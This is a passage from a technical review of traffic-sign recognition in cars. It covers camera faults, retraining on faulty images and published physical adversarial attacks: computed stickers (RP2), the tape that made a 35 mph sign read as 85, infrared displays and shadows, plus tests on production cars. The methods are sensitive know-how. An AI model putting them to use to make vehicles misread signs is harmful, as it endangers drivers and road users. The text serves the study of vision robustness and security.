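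Small differences in the table can mislead because windows start from a higher accuracy. On blurred Italian signs, accuracy is 79% with windows and 78% with single images, although blur seems to affect the windows more. Under the worst noise on Belgian signs, accuracy is 22.75% with or without windows.

Using more images helped more than using more networks. With the worst broken lens, combining two or three networks on a single GTSRB image still left a drop of 46.17 points, compared with 11.22 for one network using three images. Using several networks on a window of images reduced the worst noise drop from 37.71 to 27.21 points but increased the broken-lens drop from 11.22 to 14.32. Atif and colleagues suggest that an additional network can cause an error in the final step when it misclassifies an image that the first network classified correctly.

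These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each comes from the network or combination that performed best under that fault. A car's designers have to choose one system before they know which fault will occur.

### Why AlexNet held up better than InceptionV3

AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the three networks, was the most accurate single-image classifier under wrong brightness, a broken lens, ice, noise and raindrops on all three datasets. On unaltered GTSRB images, however, it was the least accurate, at 96.07%, compared with 98.03% for InceptionV3 and 99.35% for MobileNetV2. InceptionV3 was not the best network on GTSRB under any fault.

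To find out why, the researchers used LIME, which estimates how much each area of an image contributes to a classifier's answer by hiding different areas and measuring how the answer changes. In the examples they examined, AlexNet relied on strong features scattered over the sign, while InceptionV3's strongest features lay close together. A scratch across that area could remove most of InceptionV3's evidence but only part of AlexNet's.

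This explanation is plausible for scratches and ice, which cover some parts of the sign and leave others visible. It works less well for noise and wrong brightness, which affect the whole image. It is also based on only a handful of pictures. On the Italian signs, InceptionV3 was the best single network under seven of the 13 faults, so its weakness isn't general.

### Eight classes, cropped images and 419 signs

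The three countries use different signs, so the researchers merged the types into nine broad groups based on shape, colour and content, eight of which occur in GTSRB. Speed limits of 30 and 80 km/h belong to the same group, so a network that mistook one for the other would still be marked correct, although most confusions in the 2011 final were between similar signs like these.

Merging the classes probably makes some faults look milder than they are. Blur can erase the digits on a speed-limit sign long before it hides the red ring, so a drop of 4.76 points is little indication of whether a car could still read the limit. Missing colour, however, may look worse than it would with all 43 classes, because a network trained only to tell broad groups apart can rely on colour and make little use of the digits.

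The merged groups also differ in size. Speed limits make up about a third of GTSRB, so a classifier that always output "red circle" would be right at least a third of the time. The best single network did not do much better under the worst noise, scoring 42%.

Another problem is that the researchers applied the faults to cropped signs, the only images GTSRB contains. For several faults, they used stock pictures of dirt, ice and broken glass. A crop around a sign 48 pixels wide is about 58 pixels across, while the original camera picture was 1,360 pixels wide. If a pattern made for a whole picture is shrunk to fit the crop, it becomes about 23 times smaller relative to the sign. A water drop that should be 100 pixels wide, enough to cover the sign, becomes a dot about four pixels wide.

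The experiment puts a complete set of cracks on every sign, which is too harsh a test, because in a real car a crack in one corner of the picture would leave most signs uncovered. But the test is also too mild, because the cracks and drops are finer than they should be and leave gaps through which the sign remains visible.

The difference can be large for dead pixels. The most severe version blackens 1,000 pixels, or 30% of a 58 by 58 crop. If 1,000 dead pixels were spread over the whole sensor, such a crop would contain two or three. The simulation understates chromatic aberration, however. It puts the colour fringes at the edges and corners of the crop, which are mostly background, but in a real picture they would run across the whole of a sign near the edge of the frame. This may be why chromatic aberration was the easiest fault in the study.

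The window results also come from far fewer cases than the single-image results. The GTSRB window percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 419, the number of test signs, so each sign apparently contributed one result. A drop of 0.24 points is therefore one more misclassified sign. A perfect score on 419 signs is still compatible with a true error rate of 0.7%, by the calculation in the section on the benchmark. The single-image figures cover all 30 images of each sign, including the small, distant ones. If the windows contained only the last and largest images, part of their advantage came from the shorter distance.

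A more serious doubt is that the study may have tested its networks on signs that were also in the training set. It tested on 419 signs, but the official test set has 421. It trained on 1,307 signs, the same number as in the official training set, which combines the 888 training signs and 419 test signs of the online round. The numbers alone don't prove an overlap, but one would help explain why windows did so much better on GTSRB than on the other datasets.

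Each Belgian window contains three images taken at the same moment by separate cameras, and the researchers gave all three the same fault. Ice might affect several cameras at once, but three lenses are unlikely to crack together. A car with one damaged camera and two good ones should therefore do better than the results in the table.

Adding camera faults to whole street pictures before cutting out the signs, as Temel and colleagues did with artificial weather, would solve the problem of size. The fault should also stay in the same place in the picture while the sign moves past it, so that a tester can see whether a longer window recovers the sign.

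### Training on faulty images

In *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) then retrained the same three networks on the original images plus copies altered by the 13 faults. They compared these with networks trained in the usual way, on original images that they had only shifted and rescaled. All the tests used single images and the same broad classes. The table gives the best network's accuracy, in per cent, under the most harmful version of each fault, with and without faulty images in training.

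| Test images | German | Italian | Belgian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.4 → 100 | 96.0 → 99.2 | 99.7 → 99.9 |
| No colour | 86.1 → 100 | 81.2 → 98.2 | 59.8 → 98.6 |
| Ice | 72.9 → 100 | 36.2 → 89.4 | 60.3 → 97.6 |
| Broken lens | 46.9 → 90.2 | 60.7 → 94.8 | 46.5 → 99.6 |
| Wrong brightness | 59.2 → 99.0 | 35.9 → 45.8 | 32.4 → 66.8 |
| No noise reduction | 41.9 → 99.9 | 31.7 → 64.9 | 22.8 → 85.9 |

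The gains are large, and in most cases bigger than those from windows. AlexNet had done best before, but with the new training MobileNetV2 and InceptionV3 improved more and overtook it, so AlexNet's earlier advantage depended on how the networks had been trained.

The remaining brightness errors are consistent with overexposure removing detail. The retrained networks coped well with dark images and lost much of their accuracy only on bright images of Italian and Belgian signs. On GTSRB, the best network still classified 99% of the images correctly at the worst brightness level. Atif and colleagues suggest that the large number of training images and their high resolution limited the losses from noise. But most GTSRB images are small, and neither factor would restore detail lost to overexposure. If the test signs were also in the training set, a network could have memorised any faint traces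 that remained.

The test also used the same 103 fault versions as the training, so a network may learn to ignore those four pictures of ice without learning to cope with ice in general. The method of Jöckel and colleagues reduces this risk. A stricter test would keep some of the ice pictures out of the training set.

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers trained MobileNetV2 on Italian signs with one fault at a time. Its accuracy under the worst ice was 30.4% after ordinary training, 84.5% after training with ice, and at most 42.8% after training with any other single fault. A manufacturer who leaves a fault out of the training set therefore can't count on the others to make up for it.

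Training on faulty images sometimes raised accuracy on unaltered ones too. In the same experiment, adding images with a broken lens raised it from 96.0% to 99.2% on Italian signs, almost as much as adding all 13 faults. One reason may be that the Italian photographs already include poor light and bad weather, so the altered copies resemble some of the harder test images. Longer training may also have contributed. Networks trained with and without the faults all went through their training set ten times, but the set with all the faults was many times larger, so networks trained on it adjusted their weights far more often.

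Atif and colleagues again use LIME to explain the improvement. In their examples, the retrained MobileNetV2 relied on a few strong features, while the ordinary version used many weak ones from all over the image. This doesn't fit well with their earlier explanation that AlexNet did well because its features were spread out and InceptionV3 did badly because its features were concentrated. Strong features are an advantage in both explanations, but the two differ on whether a network should depend on only a few. Hiding the same parts of many signs and comparing the errors would test this more directly than looking at a few heat maps.

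Even the retrained networks can't identify a sign that the camera didn't record. The researchers therefore planned to add a detector that rejects images too damaged to classify. A later section covers this approach.

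## Stickers and other deliberate changes to a sign

Unlike bad weather or a worn camera, a person who alters a sign can deliberately exploit a classifier's weaknesses. How well the classifier withstands this depends on what the attacker knows about it, what the attacker can physically change and which wrong answer the attacker wants. Security researchers call a statement of these three things a threat model. A claim that a network "resists stickers" means little without one, because the same network may withstand an attacker who knows nothing about it and fail against one who has a copy of its weights.

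### Knowledge, reach and aim

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's design and weights and can calculate how every pixel affects the answer, as gradient methods such as PGD do. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) assumed this access in the best-known sticker experiment, reported in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's software, and that future defences should be based on knowing what the strongest attacker can do.

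In a black-box attack, the attacker can only give images to the network and look at its output. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) assumes that this output includes the class probabilities, which an attacker might get through a debugging interface. A program can then try changes one after another and keep those that make the wrong answer more probable. The search is much harder if the attacker sees only the final speed limit on a dashboard, because most small changes don't alter the displayed limit.

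In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a model they own and uses it against one whose internals they don't know. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, credit a group led by Papernot with the first black-box attack on GTSRB classifiers. The group trained a substitute network on the target's outputs, and changes computed on the substitute also fooled the target.

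Most studies assume that the attacker can reach the sign but not the car, and so has no control over the background, the weather or the camera's distance. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) assumes that the attacker can reach the car but not the sign, and puts the sticker on the camera lens, where it affects everything the camera sees. The first section defines tampering as a change to a sign or to the light falling on it, so a lens sticker doesn't count, even when the intent is the same. The car's software would have to treat it as a camera fault.

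An attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack). A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment in which a printed stop sign with a computed pattern fooled a test car's detector at 25 and 20 m. A second network, which marks the outline of each object, still found the sign at those distances.

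Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the two signs involved. In simulations on GTSRB images, Zimmer's team got lower speed-limit signs classified as the highest limit in up to 99.9% of cases, but a stop sign classified as a speed limit in at most 76.4%. Speed-limit signs differ from each other only in their digits, while a stop sign differs from them in shape, colour and text.

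### Whether the model or the sign is at fault

One way to decide where the fault lies is to ask whether a person could read the sign correctly in the camera's picture. If a person could and the network can't, the network is at fault. If the person can't either, the information was already missing from the picture.

A band's sticker on a speed-limit sign is a deliberate change, but nobody put it there to cause a misreading, so it isn't tampering. If the digits remain clear and the network gets them wrong, the fault lies with the model alone. But the camera image would be the same if an attacker had put the sticker there. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tested plain black or white stickers, with no computed pattern, and searched only for the best positions. On Street View images of American signs, these stickers produced wrong answers with up to 90% confidence. An innocent sticker could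 land in one of those positions by chance.

Graffiti is tampering only if the painter wants the sign misread. A misreading is the model's error if the number is still legible under the graffiti. When paint covers the number, the main problem is the sign, and a careful driver would look for the next one. Even then, the model can err by reporting a speed limit with high confidence.

The security company McAfee published the best-known tape case in February 2020. Its researchers first computed stickers that caused their own classifier, which viewed signs through a webcam, to misread them. The stickers had to be in particular positions, because randomly placed ones did not cause errors. The researchers then tried the stickers on the Mobileye cameras of two 2016 Teslas, without access to the cameras' software, and the cameras read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The error persisted as the researchers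 used fewer stickers, and eventually a strip of black tape about 5 cm long, which lengthened one stroke of the 3, was enough to cause it.

The tape began as a transfer attack, but nobody computed the change, so it isn't an adversarial example in the strict sense. It also changed the sign's content a little, since a longer stroke makes a 3 look more like an 8. According to The Drive's *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, the researchers looked for changes that would still let a person easily read 35. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* says instead that a passing driver would almost never notice the change. A driver could miss the tape and still misread the number. McAfee reports that many people didn't realise the sign had been altered, but doesn't say how many read the number correctly.

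The fault in this case is probably shared. The tape made the sign less clear, and the model made far too much of it. A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car did not seem to make the mistake, though McAfee calls that testing "very limited" and describes the whole work as "highly academic at this time". (The next section covers how cars respond to such readings.)

A model is most clearly at fault when it misreads a sign that a computed pattern has left legible. The same is true when someone casts a shadow on the sign on purpose. People read signs through the shadows of trees and poles every day, and the attacker's shadow is no harder to read through. But the shadow leaves no mark, so an investigator who inspects the sign after a crash, once the attacker has left, would find nothing wrong.

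Infrared light is a harder case, because many camera sensors record it and people can't see it. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) put an infrared display in front of a German 30 km/h sign. The most common wrong answer was "no vehicles", a red ring around an empty white disc, which suggests that the light had washed out the number in the picture. A driver would still see a normal 30 sign, but a person looking at the camera's picture might make the same mistake as the network. Much of the error would then come from the camera, which recorded light that is irrelevant to reading the sign.

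Pavlitska and colleagues also describe signs with lenticular printing, which look different from different angles. The driver and the camera may then see different signs and each read theirs correctly, so the fault is entirely in the sign.

### How the 2017 sticker attack worked

Many earlier adversarial examples changed each pixel of an image file very slightly. Such changes rarely work on a real sign, because printers reproduce colours imperfectly and a distant camera can't detect faint patterns. An attacker also can't alter the background behind the sign. Eykholt and colleagues therefore computed patterns that were strong enough for a camera to detect, covered only the sign and resembled graffiti, which people tend to ignore.

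They called the method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It searches for the pattern *δ* that minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS}(\delta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[J\big(f(x+T_x(M\delta)),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

The mask *M* is zero except in the areas of the sign that the pattern may cover. The first term penalises large changes, and *λ* sets the size of that penalty. The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't produce. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances to all the printable colours, so a colour that the printer can match exactly adds zero to the score.

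The last term makes the pattern robust to changes in viewing conditions. The researchers photographed the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, then artificially varied its brightness and position in the images. For each photograph *x*, the function *T* turns and scales the pattern to fit the sign. *J* measures how far the network's output is from the attacker's chosen answer *y*\*, and the method averages this error over all the photographs.

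A small example shows the effect of averaging. Suppose that one pattern gives the chosen answer a probability of 99.9% close up but 30% from far away, while another gives it 60% at both distances. With the usual error measure, the negative logarithm of the probability, the average errors are

$$\frac{0.001+1.204}{2}\approx 0.60 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.51.$$

The method selects the second pattern, although its average probability is lower. A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so a pattern that works moderately well throughout is more useful to an attacker than one that works perfectly at a single distance. The average does not guarantee that the pattern will work from every position.

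### Results for the American classifier

The researchers tested two networks. One, LISA-CNN, is a small network with three convolutional layers. They trained it on the 17 most common signs in LISA, an American dataset, and it classified 91% of the test images correctly.

In the laboratory test, they photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 m away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the altered sign as the attacker intended and classified the unaltered sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by test, they fixed a smartphone to a car, started filming about 76 m from the sign and approached at up to 32 km/h. They classified every tenth frame.

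For the stop sign, the chosen answer was a speed limit of 45 mph.

| Altered sign | Laboratory | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, pattern over the whole face | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign, stickers resembling abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign, stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | not reported |
| Right-turn warning, pattern on the arrow only | 73.3% | not reported |

In the second row, which is the headline result, the laboratory figure of 100% means 15 out of 15 photographs of one stop sign. Even if these had been independent random samples, 15 out of 15 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%, by the formula in the section on the benchmark. The drive-by figure also comes from a single altered sign, on one stretch of road.

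In the laboratory, the network's confidence in its wrong answers was not very high. With the abstract stickers, its confidence in "45" ranged from 37% to 79%, and "stop" often ranked second. The graffiti stickers failed from five positions, all within about 3 m of the sign, and from four of those the network still classified the sign as "stop". From farther away, the stickers succeeded every time.

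The success rate for the right-turn sign depends on what counts as success. The attack had a targeted success rate of 73.3%, meaning that the network gave the intended wrong answer in that share of the laboratory pictures. In the other four pictures it gave a different wrong answer, so it misread the sign in every picture.

### Results for the GTSRB classifier

The second network, GTSRB-CNN, has a multi-scale design like the one Sermanet and LeCun entered in the 2011 competition. The researchers had no German stop sign for their physical tests, so they replaced the German stop-sign images in the GTSRB training, validation and test sets with American ones from LISA. The network's accuracy of 95.7% was measured on this modified test set, so it isn't a normal GTSRB score.

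After the replacement, all the network's stop-sign images came from American cameras and all its other images from a German one, so it could have learned to identify stop signs partly by the camera. This does not seem to have been a big problem, because the network correctly classified 99.4% of 181 stop-sign images that the researchers had taken themselves.

They then put stickers resembling abstract art on the stop sign to make the network classify it as an 80 km/h speed limit sign. The network did so in 12 of the 15 laboratory positions (80%) and in 87.5% of the drive-by frames. In the other three laboratory positions, it classified the sign as "stop" twice and "keep right" once.

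GTSRB-CNN's errors had much higher confidence scores than LISA-CNN's. Ten of its 12 "speed limit 80" answers scored above 80%, a level LISA-CNN never reached with the same kind of sticker. A system that ignored answers below 80% would have rejected every successful laboratory picture for LISA-CNN but only two for GTSRB-CNN. The researchers attacked only an American stop sign, so the experiment doesn't show how easily someone could alter a German speed-limit sign.

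In both tests, the researchers had cropped each picture by hand to match the framing they used when computing the pattern. They later repeated the abstract-sticker attack with partly random crops, which are closer to what a detector delivers. LISA-CNN gave the attacker's chosen answer in 70% of cases and a wrong answer of any kind in 90%. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. Poor cropping made it harder for the attacker to control the answer but did not make the system safer, although some of these errors may have come from the crops themselves.

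Eykholt's group also tested the attack only on classifiers. Pavlitska and colleagues report that another team soon showed that the altered stop signs did not fool two standard detectors. Later attacks, including one from Eykholt's group, did fool detectors.

### Patches and edge patterns

Researchers have since used RP2 as a standard test. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. Four networks without a special defence classified photographs of the sign from four distances and were right in 6 of 16 cases. The researchers had computed the bars on other models, which made this a transfer attack. An attacker with direct access to the four networks could probably have caused more errors.

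A patch in the middle of a sign is easy to notice, because drivers look there for the number or symbol. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined their pattern to a narrow ring along the sign's outer edge. They trained a second network to generate the ring. The training rewarded lowering the classifier's score for the correct answer and penalised colours and textures that stood out from the sign.

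The team tested the rings on 265 images of Chinese signs in 53 classes. In the digital tests, the highest success rate over 100 rounds of training was between 80% and 92% against each of four classifiers. For one classifier, the rate varied between 31% and 84% over those rounds.

For the physical test, the researchers printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone. The rings fooled the network they had been computed for 78.3% of the time and three other networks 43% to 52% of the time. This is good evidence that edge patterns can survive printing and transfer to other networks. But the rates are probably inflated, because the researchers chose the samples that had transferred best in the digital test.

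It's less clear that drivers would overlook the rings. Ji and colleagues judged this by formulas for image similarity, but a test with people would settle the question. On their colour scale, a difference of 10 or more is "clearly noticeable", yet the training penalised only average differences above 12.

### Natural-looking changes and shadows

Other researchers disguise the change as something that people expect to see on a road. Ji and colleagues mention patterns that imitate rust, snow and ordinary graffiti, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe artificial raindrops. A disguise may make an attack less reliable. In tests by Eykholt's team, stickers that looked like graffiti succeeded in 10 of 15 positions, while abstract stickers succeeded in all 15. The team suggests that the graffiti may have done worse partly because its lettering matched the sign's most vulnerable areas poorly.

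An attacker can also start with something that isn't a traffic sign. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, *DARTS* altered logos and advertisements until a classifier mistook them for a particular sign. This is called an appearing attack, and like the lens sticker, it doesn't fit a definition of tampering that mentions only changes to signs.

*Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) describes an attack that casts a shadow on the sign without touching it. A search program chooses the shadow by querying the classifier, so the attacker doesn't need the classifier's weights. The survey *Single-Image Shadow Removal Using Deep Learning* (2024) reports that the attack misled networks both in image files and on real objects.

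Ji and colleagues compared the shadow method with their rings on one network and found similar success rates. On average, the shadows changed the pixels about three times as much as the rings did. People are used to shadows and largely ignore them, so this doesn't make the shadows three times as noticeable.

### Infrared light

The newest attacks use light that drivers can't see. Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto signs and report success rates of up to 100% in physical tests, including some from a moving car. In their simulations on GTSRB, success depended heavily on the surrounding light. The success rate for turning a stop sign into a speed limit fell from about 76% at best to about 15% at 5,000 lux, the brightest setting, which represents a brightly lit outdoor scene. When any wrong answer counted, the attack still succeeded in about 68% of cases at that setting. The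 simulations don't cover direct sunlight, which can be many times brighter.

The display used by Kühr and colleagues emits its own infrared light and stays at the sign, where the attacker can switch it on remotely when a particular car approaches. The team tested it with networks trained on GTSRB, filming for 30 seconds at each distance. With the largest display, two networks misread the German 30 km/h sign in 2% to 17% of the frames at 5 m, but in 41% to 100% at 10 to 20 m. With the light switched off, both networks read every frame correctly, so the device itself wasn't hiding the number.

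The researchers also drove a car towards a smaller display at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park. Over five approaches, seven networks misread between 23% and 98% of the frames. The display doesn't work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposure is then too short to capture the whole pattern. It also works only on cameras without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say many modern cars have such cameras, because filters cost money and impair vision at night.

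### Why the success rates are hard to compare

These results don't form a ranking. The table shows how much the physical tests differ.

| Study | Altered sign | Distance from the camera | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | American stop and right-turn signs | 1.5–12 m, and a drive-by from 76 m | The attacker's chosen answer |
| Ji and colleagues | Small prints of Chinese signs | 0.5–1.5 m | Any wrong answer |
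| *Distilling Vision-Language Models* | American 35 mph sign | 0.8–4.6 m | Any wrong answer |
| Kühr and colleagues | Stop sign and German 30 km/h sign | 5–20 m, and a drive from 30 m | Any wrong answer |

Some of the distances tested are too short to matter for driving. An A4 print about 20 cm wide at 1.5 m looks as large as a 60 cm sign at 4.5 m. A car slowing gently for a stop sign would have started braking long before that, so a misreading at 4.5 m would come too late to affect the decision to brake.

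The networks differ too, even when they have the same name. Ji and colleagues also attacked a "GTSRB-CNN", but they had trained theirs on Chinese signs. Eykholt's LISA-CNN distinguished 17 classes and classified 91% of the test images correctly. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) trained the same design on the 16 classes with the best images, and this version classified 98.7% of the validation images correctly. A defence that looks better on the second version may do so partly because the data are cleaner.

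The range of signs tested is also narrow. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks* measured robustness to the sticker attack on only 40 stop-sign images. Of the 19 attacks in the survey by Pavlitska and colleagues, 13 used GTSRB, but several physical tests altered only a stop sign. The stop sign is an unusual choice because its shape makes it one of the hardest signs to confuse with another, and because speed-limit signs matter more to today's speed-assistance systems.

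Most studies also count success per image. A success rate of 99.70% over 30 seconds of video from a fixed camera is closer to one successful trial than to hundreds, because the frames are even more alike than the images of one GTSRB track.

The order of the errors matters as well, because two attacks that each fool a network in two thirds of the frames can affect a car differently. If one attack fails throughout the last third of the approach, the car gets a run of correct readings just before it passes the sign and may correct itself. If the other fails in scattered frames and produces the same wrong answer in all the rest, a vote over five frames will usually choose that wrong answer.

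## From one misread image to a misinformed car

The speed limit shown on a dashboard normally comes from many video frames, and the system has to find the sign in a frame before reading it. In 2017, researchers began to debate whether stickers that fool a classifier on cropped pictures would affect a moving car.

### The dispute of 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) altered pictures of stop signs to hide them from the detector YOLO. They printed the pictures on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, which corresponds to a few metres for a full-sized sign. At 0.5 m, their iterative attack cut the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 m, YOLO detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The team also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it. The detector rarely made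 a mistake, although it misclassified one print as a sports ball in two frames. They concluded that such a pattern works only from a narrow range of distances, so a majority vote over the frames would correct the error.

This was weaker evidence than the title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, so the alterations could raise the miss rate by at most 28 percentage points. The team also computed each alteration for a single photograph. Eykholt and colleagues computed their stickers for many distances and angles, but they cropped the pictures by hand before giving them to a classifier.

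Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, therefore ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos of those stickered signs. Both detected the signs about as well as ordinary stop signs. The paper gives several reasons why results from a classifier may not apply to a detector. A detector's boxes are imprecise, so the pattern sits in a different place in each box, whereas a classifier's neat crop removes most of the effects of distance and angle. A detector also sees the sign's surroundings. And the classifiers worked on 32 by 32 pixels, while each YOLO prediction uses at least 64 by 64, so an attacker probably has to change more pixels.

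Some systems, like the one Mishra and colleagues built, pass the detector's crops to a separate classifier, so Lu and colleagues went too far when they said that no application needs to classify close crops of signs. Stickers only have to fool the classifier in such a system, because the detector passes on any sign it finds. The objection about imprecise boxes still applies, but the network trained on GTSRB also misread every stickered sign when Eykholt's team cropped the pictures partly at random.

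The sceptics had claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, and by December 2017 they had done it themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used videos of cars approaching stop signs to compute three patterns that worked from many viewpoints. All three reliably fooled detectors when the researchers inserted them into video files. As printed signs, two fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally. The third, which changed the sign most drastically, worked better.

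In the same month, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported new stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was close, when it would probably be too late for a car to brake safely.

The full results came about seven months later, from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, the pattern has to keep the sign's probability low in every box. The team therefore minimised

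$$J = \max_{b}\; P_b(\text{stop}),$$

the highest stop-sign probability in any box *b*. They also moved and rotated the sign at random during the computation, because their early patterns failed as soon as the sign moved within the picture. The table shows the share of video frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Detector | Poster, indoors | Poster, outdoors | Stickers, indoors | Stickers, outdoors |
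|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, used to compute the patterns | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, a transfer attack | 85.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These results showed that a physical pattern can fool a detector. They also support part of the sceptics' case, since the attack needed a new computation and was much weaker outdoors and on another model. Filming began only 9 m from the sign, but a car braking gently from 50 km/h needs about 32 m to stop, so the videos don't cover the distances at which the car would have to start braking.

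The team also put stickers on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO detected stop signs there in 25% to 79% of the frames. They acknowledged that they had tested the detector on its own, and they assumed that a real car would act on what its detector found in the majority of frames. Later tests showed that many production cars don't work that way.

### Between the detector and the driver

After detection, a car's software may combine frames by voting or tracking, keep the result in memory and compare it with a map before the driver sees anything. Each step can remove an error or preserve it. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of attacks on self-driving systems, reports that tracking made attacks harder, but that carefully computed patterns still got past it.

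A car can catch a misread sign by checking it against a map, provided the map is right. In an on-road case study, Zhao and colleagues linked the signs their system recognised to positions on a map. If a car builds its map this way, a misread sign could be recorded in the same map the car uses to check its readings.

A frame-by-frame score doesn't measure what the driver sees, because the car's display also has rules for when to show a sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tested cars displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign. This makes sense, because the limit applies from there. One car displayed a stop sign from the moment it detected the sign until it had passed it.

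### Thirty combinations on four cars

At NDSS 2025, a security conference, Wang's team presented a study of whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. Of six earlier studies that had hidden or faked signs with physical patches or posters, only two had tested production cars, and each had tested only one car model.

The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They tested only hiding attacks, on a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign.

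Wang's team chose three attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the original teams had published their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with those teams' advice. On the original target models, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better (84.5%, against 60.5% for the original).

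The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patterns for each type of sign. The four cars had five sign-reading functions between them, making 30 combinations.

| Car | Function | Patterns tried | Patterns that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop sign | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop sign | 6 | 2 |
| C2 | 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 |
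| C3 | 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | 25 mph sign | 6 | 0 |

The team drove past each altered sign three times, starting about 50 m away, and counted an attack as successful if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The two successful patterns were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLO v5, and both worked in all three runs. FTE had worked on an unnamed car in its original study but failed on all four cars here.

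The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%. The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8%, an average of 51.6%, but they measured something different. The 6.67% is a share of whole approaches to a sign, whereas the 18.9%, for example, is the share of outdoor frames in which Faster R-CNN missed the stickered stop sign in 2018.

The low average also matters less to an attacker who can choose the target. Anyone who knew that C2 was vulnerable could use a pattern that worked every time. Two of six patterns hid a stop sign from the C2, which matters more to its owner than the average does.

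### How far the car tests go

The researchers tested on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm. They kept to the site's speed limit of 5 mph, or about 8 km/h. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h. It gets about six times as many frames to detect the sign, which probably makes hiding the sign harder than in normal traffic.

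Three runs can't show that an attack never works. By the calculation used earlier for GTSRB, three failures out of three are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, and three successes with a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues point out that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change completely.

They report that the overall rate is statistically significant, but the 30 combinations aren't independent, and both successes came from the same function of the same car. They also estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different cameras in different models.

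### Testing the cars' memory

To find out why so many attacks failed, Wang's team tested whether the cars remember signs. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past where the sign had been.

C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after a minute, and displayed the 25 mph limit as they passed the empty spot. C2 also kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot. C1 no longer had the stop sign in memory after 20 seconds, the shortest interval tested.

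In this design, which the researchers call spatial memorisation, a car keeps a detected sign in memory until it has passed the sign's position. Ordinary object tracking typically retains an object for at most about three seconds after losing sight of it. Spatial memorisation helps when a lorry blocks the view or the car waits in a queue, because the sign still applies.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. It can't be the whole explanation, because all six patterns failed on C1, which showed no such memory for stop signs. The only car the patterns fooled was C2, which did have the memory. Many of the patterns may have transferred badly to software they weren't computed for.

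### Hiding and appearing

When a car remembers the signs it detects, hiding a sign becomes harder, because the attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it. Memory also makes it easier to fake a sign, since one false detection may be enough to store it.

Suppose a car has *m* independent chances to detect and store a sign during an approach, and the attack succeeds at chance *j* with probability *f*. The probabilities of success over the whole approach are

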